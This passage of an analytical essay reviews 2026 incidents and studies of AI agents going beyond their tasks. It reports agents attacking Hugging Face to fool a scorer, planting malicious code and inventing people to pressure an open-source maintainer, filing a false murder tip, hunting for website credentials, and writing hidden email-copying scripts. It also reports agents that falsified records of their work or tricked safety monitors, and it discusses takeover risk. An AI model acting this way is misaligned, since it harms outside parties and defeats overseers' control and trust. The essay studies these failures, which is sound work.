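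These agents were probably closer to the AI that has to cure a cancer than to the broom with its full cauldron. They had almost no chance of passing honestly, so nearly any new approach could improve their odds, and some had enough computing budget to run for days. Activity against Hugging Face had dropped sharply by the morning of 12 July, partly because many runs had ended and partly because the agents had found little that would help them deceive the scorer. An agent that wanted access for its own sake would have had a reason to keep it.

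But some of these agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results would help the others. A maximiser that cared only about its own task would not have done this. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and out of scope, and joined because they thought it would benefit the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. One researcher said that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this, but the investigation didn't cover their training.

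The motives are less certain than the numbers. The investigators used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and they warn that it made mistakes and often adopted the agent's point of view. About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained false records of what the agent had done, though every case they found was a small test.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a smaller incident on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated computer network. In ten runs, the agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet:

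| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. On the day AISI published, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation had found similar behaviour and some of the attempts had succeeded.

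Nine runs in 43 is 21 percent, but the runs weren't independent. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort, and some agents reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind. A repeat of the experiment could easily produce a much higher or lower rate.

AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think it couldn't solve the challenge without going outside the intended scope. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. As OpenAI points out, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several they couldn't, but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. A human tester would hardly need to be told not to deceive strangers there. In other runs, the agent went out of bounds even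 though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and presented it as better behaved than Sol. Socket, a security company, reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time in one of OpenAI's tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also tested both models in realistic browsing and office work, and found Astra much less likely to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or get round controls.

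AISI tested a version of Astra before release, in a full simulation with the hacking filters off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its scope without being asked to, planting malicious code in software that others would install. The figure for Sol was 6.3 percent, as The Next Web reported in September.

Both sets of results could be right. AISI's figure counts completed attacks, which depend on a model's skill as well as on how often it tries. If both models had tried in 30 percent of runs, with Astra nearly always succeeding and Sol succeeding one time in five, AISI's results would have been much the same. In that case Astra would try to exceed its scope no more often than Sol in this setting, but would be more dangerous when it did. The two sets of tests also used different tasks, and a model that stays within its limits on one kind of task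 may not do so on another.

OpenAI shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Reuters.

### Cases from October and November

*AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three more cases on 9 October. Its agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, submitted a federal form against instructions, and taken data from a state website without paying for it. The Nigerian Tribune's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* dates the false tip to July and lists a June case in which an OpenAI research agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics.

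On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a mathematics test called FrontierMath. The company Trajectory Labs had asked them for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that didn't exist. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of the incident, says that the agents looked for administrators' credentials and some posed as members of staff. Epoch AI counted more than 200 attempts in three hours to reach its evaluation records. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

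Nobody told these agents to attack a website, but Trajectory Labs had deliberately given them an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. Those instructions turned a request for a few answers into an open-ended goal, so the case is poor evidence that agents extend limited tasks by themselves, and better evidence that a user can easily remove the limits.

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient after its context was reset, though it never ran them (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). OpenAI suspects the cause was training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model reads.

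### Competing with other programs

A study published in November 2026 tested more directly whether agents would take resources from others. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, gave 13 models limited tasks on simulated systems where they had to compete or share with other programs. They designed five situations, with 20 cases of each:

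| The agent's task | What counted as harmful |
| --- | --- |
| Train a program to classify data, with very little free memory | Shutting down another program to free its memory |
| Write a literature review from a source that limits requests | Using up the shared allowance, or shutting down the other program |
| Judge two programs that extract data | Rejecting the accurate one until the system removes it, to protect one that uses a language model |
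| Extract data faster than an older program | Locking the older program out of the database |
| Finish a job after another program has filled the shared disk | Tricking a safety monitor into removing the other program |

A case counted as a failure only if the agent did the harmful thing and a monitor using the older model GPT-4.1 missed it. Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, failed in 48 percent of these cases. Its average failure rate was 32 percent across a wider set of 400 cases, which also covered hidden schemes, cooperation between agents to break rules, and unauthorised changes to the agent's own abilities.

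When Huang and colleagues told the monitor that this model was particularly good at deception and persuasion, the failure rate in the competition cases fell to 37 percent. The model hadn't changed, so the drop was due to the monitor. Qwen may have harmed other programs in more than 48 percent of cases, since the count leaves out any attempt that the monitor caught.

In one of the memory cases, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had to load a 320-megabyte file with only about 200 megabytes free. It looked for the programs using the most memory and shut down the competing one, though it could have tried to make its own program smaller. This is a very simple case of pursuing resources as a means to a bounded task. But the instructions encouraged it by telling the agent that direct shutdowns and fights over resources were common on the system, and that it should justify its actions so that compliance rules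 wouldn't stop it gaining control. Running the same cases without those lines would show how much of the failure rate they caused.

Qwen3.5-27B scored no more than 0.3 out of 1 on separate tests of power-seeking. One measured whether it would choose power when it had no task to complete, and another measured how readily its plans for a task included gathering resources. Although it showed no strong general tendency to seek power, it harmed competitors in about half the cases designed to tempt it. A test of general tendencies would have poorly predicted its behavior under pressure.

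Tests of whether models resist shutdown are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues measured self-preservation with questions. They found dilemmas that a model always answered the same way, added a threat to the model's survival if it gave that answer, and counted how often it switched. They also counted how often a model abandoned an imaginary mission that put it at risk. The scores were middling and varied widely between models. However, an agent of the kind Omohundro described would have no reason to abandon its task to survive, so these tests measure something different. Huang and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, which found that several models in simulated workplaces tried to evade oversight or copy themselves elsewhere when the situation gave them a reason to. In ordinary use, OpenClaw ignored Yue's order to stop, but nothing in her account suggests it was trying to preserve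 itself.

### Whether language models understand unstated limits

Stuart Russell once imagined asking a superintelligent machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, the machine gives every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to test drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model that was already far from the best available, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this sole aim. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, its answer was no, because the purpose of a cure was to save lives and reduce suffering.

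Thorstad draws on Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language models understand morality well enough to be much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. A language model has learned from a vast amount of text about what people want, so it can fill in the terms that the person who set the goal forgot.

This differs from the broom, and it probably explains why people can give agents such loose instructions. But Thorstad's example only shows what a model says when asked for its opinion of a terrible plan. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also understood that they were doing something wrong, and did it anyway. Soares's distinction between what a machine knows about people's wishes and what it acts on applies to them too, even though nobody wrote them a scoring function.

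Thorstad argues more convincingly that no known error in a model's goals is nearly large enough to lead it to disempower humanity. This is also true of the incidents of 2026. Agents broke into computers, deceived people and wasted a lot of their time, but none is known to have tried to hurt anyone physically or to take power over people in general.

Agents also finish a lot of work without incident. AISI's other 112 runs contained no unsanctioned actions, although the agents had open internet access and no hacking filters. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was a large, bounded job that agents did under supervision. Copies of Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis for Wijk and colleagues, using about $400,000 of computing. The investigators found errors and poor judgement in this work but didn't catch Sol lying, although they aren't confident they would have noticed.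 Some copies of the same model had joined the attack a few weeks earlier, so the model's behaviour apparently depended a good deal on its task and on who it was working with.

### Why agents exceed their tasks

The theory of convergent instrumental goals accounts well for the outline of the Hugging Face attack. Hundreds of agents had different flags to capture, but all of them wanted information about the scorer, access to other computers, and help. The theory also predicts that agents will behave worst when their tasks are impossible. Many of the attackers had impossible tasks, as did Trajectory Labs' agents and, as far as they could tell, some of AISI's.

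It fits less well with the agents that sacrificed their own attempts, or with the email scripts. Habits from training might explain both. Developers train agents by having them attempt many tasks and reinforcing whatever earns a high score. If cheating or sharing information often raises the score, an agent may learn to do it without working out each time whether it helps. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May, two months before the attack. An agent could have learned to look for such boards because earlier ones had been useful.

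The two explanations suggest different remedies. If an agent reasons its way to an attack because its task is impossible, developers can remove impossible tasks and tell the agent that reporting failure is acceptable. If the attack is a habit, the agent may attack even when it could complete the task honestly, and developers have to change the training. AISI's runs offer some support for the second explanation, since a few agents went out of bounds even though they had all the instructions they needed. But they might have done so because the forbidden route looked easier. According to The Decoder, METR has asked for independent investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced this kind of behaviour. Until those are done, nobody can say how much training contributed.

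Misread or missing instructions are the most likely cause of Yue's deleted emails and may have contributed to AISI's incident. They can't explain the Hugging Face attack, because ExploitGym's instructions clearly allowed agents to use only the specified weakness, and the agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it.

Several of the settings were also highly artificial. Testers had switched off filters, set impossible tasks, or written prompts that presented aggression as normal. AISI can't tell how far its agents believed they were in a fictional test, and an agent that thinks a website is part of an exercise may attack it without being willing to attack a real one. These are good reasons not to apply the test rates to ordinary use. The incidents themselves are still worrying, because Hugging Face, Epoch AI and the open-source maintainer were all real, and an agent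 that can't tell an exercise from the real world isn't safe to leave unsupervised in either.

### From these agents to far more capable ones

One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Russell said at a conference in November that significant losses of control were already happening. Both are reasonable reactions to an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents on a company that had nothing to do with the test. But these agents are a long way from ones that could take over, and the evidence for that larger danger is weaker than either remark might suggest.

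The trend with capability isn't clear. In Huang and colleagues' study, the same models scored 18 to 33 percent higher on tests of bad motives when they reasoned at length before answering. Yet GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro, which was about as capable. That suggests training can make a large difference at present levels of capability, but the same training might not work in an agent that could find options its trainers had never thought of.

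Good behaviour by current agents is weak evidence of what they would do if they could seize the world's laboratories, because they have never been able to. Bostrom's hypothetical agent, whose goal is to calculate pi, behaves well as long as cooperating helps it calculate pi. Nobody has shown that language models are like this, but such an agent would have produced the same record of cancelled plans and completed tasks so far.

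The number of incidents could also be misleading. It may rise because people use more agents and test them harder, and it may fall because agents behave better or because they get better at avoiding notice. AISI found its worst case after an alert about unusual traffic, and a careful maintainer had already rejected the code. A more capable agent might have set off no alert and written code that the maintainer approved, and AISI could then have counted its run among the 112 runs without a problem.
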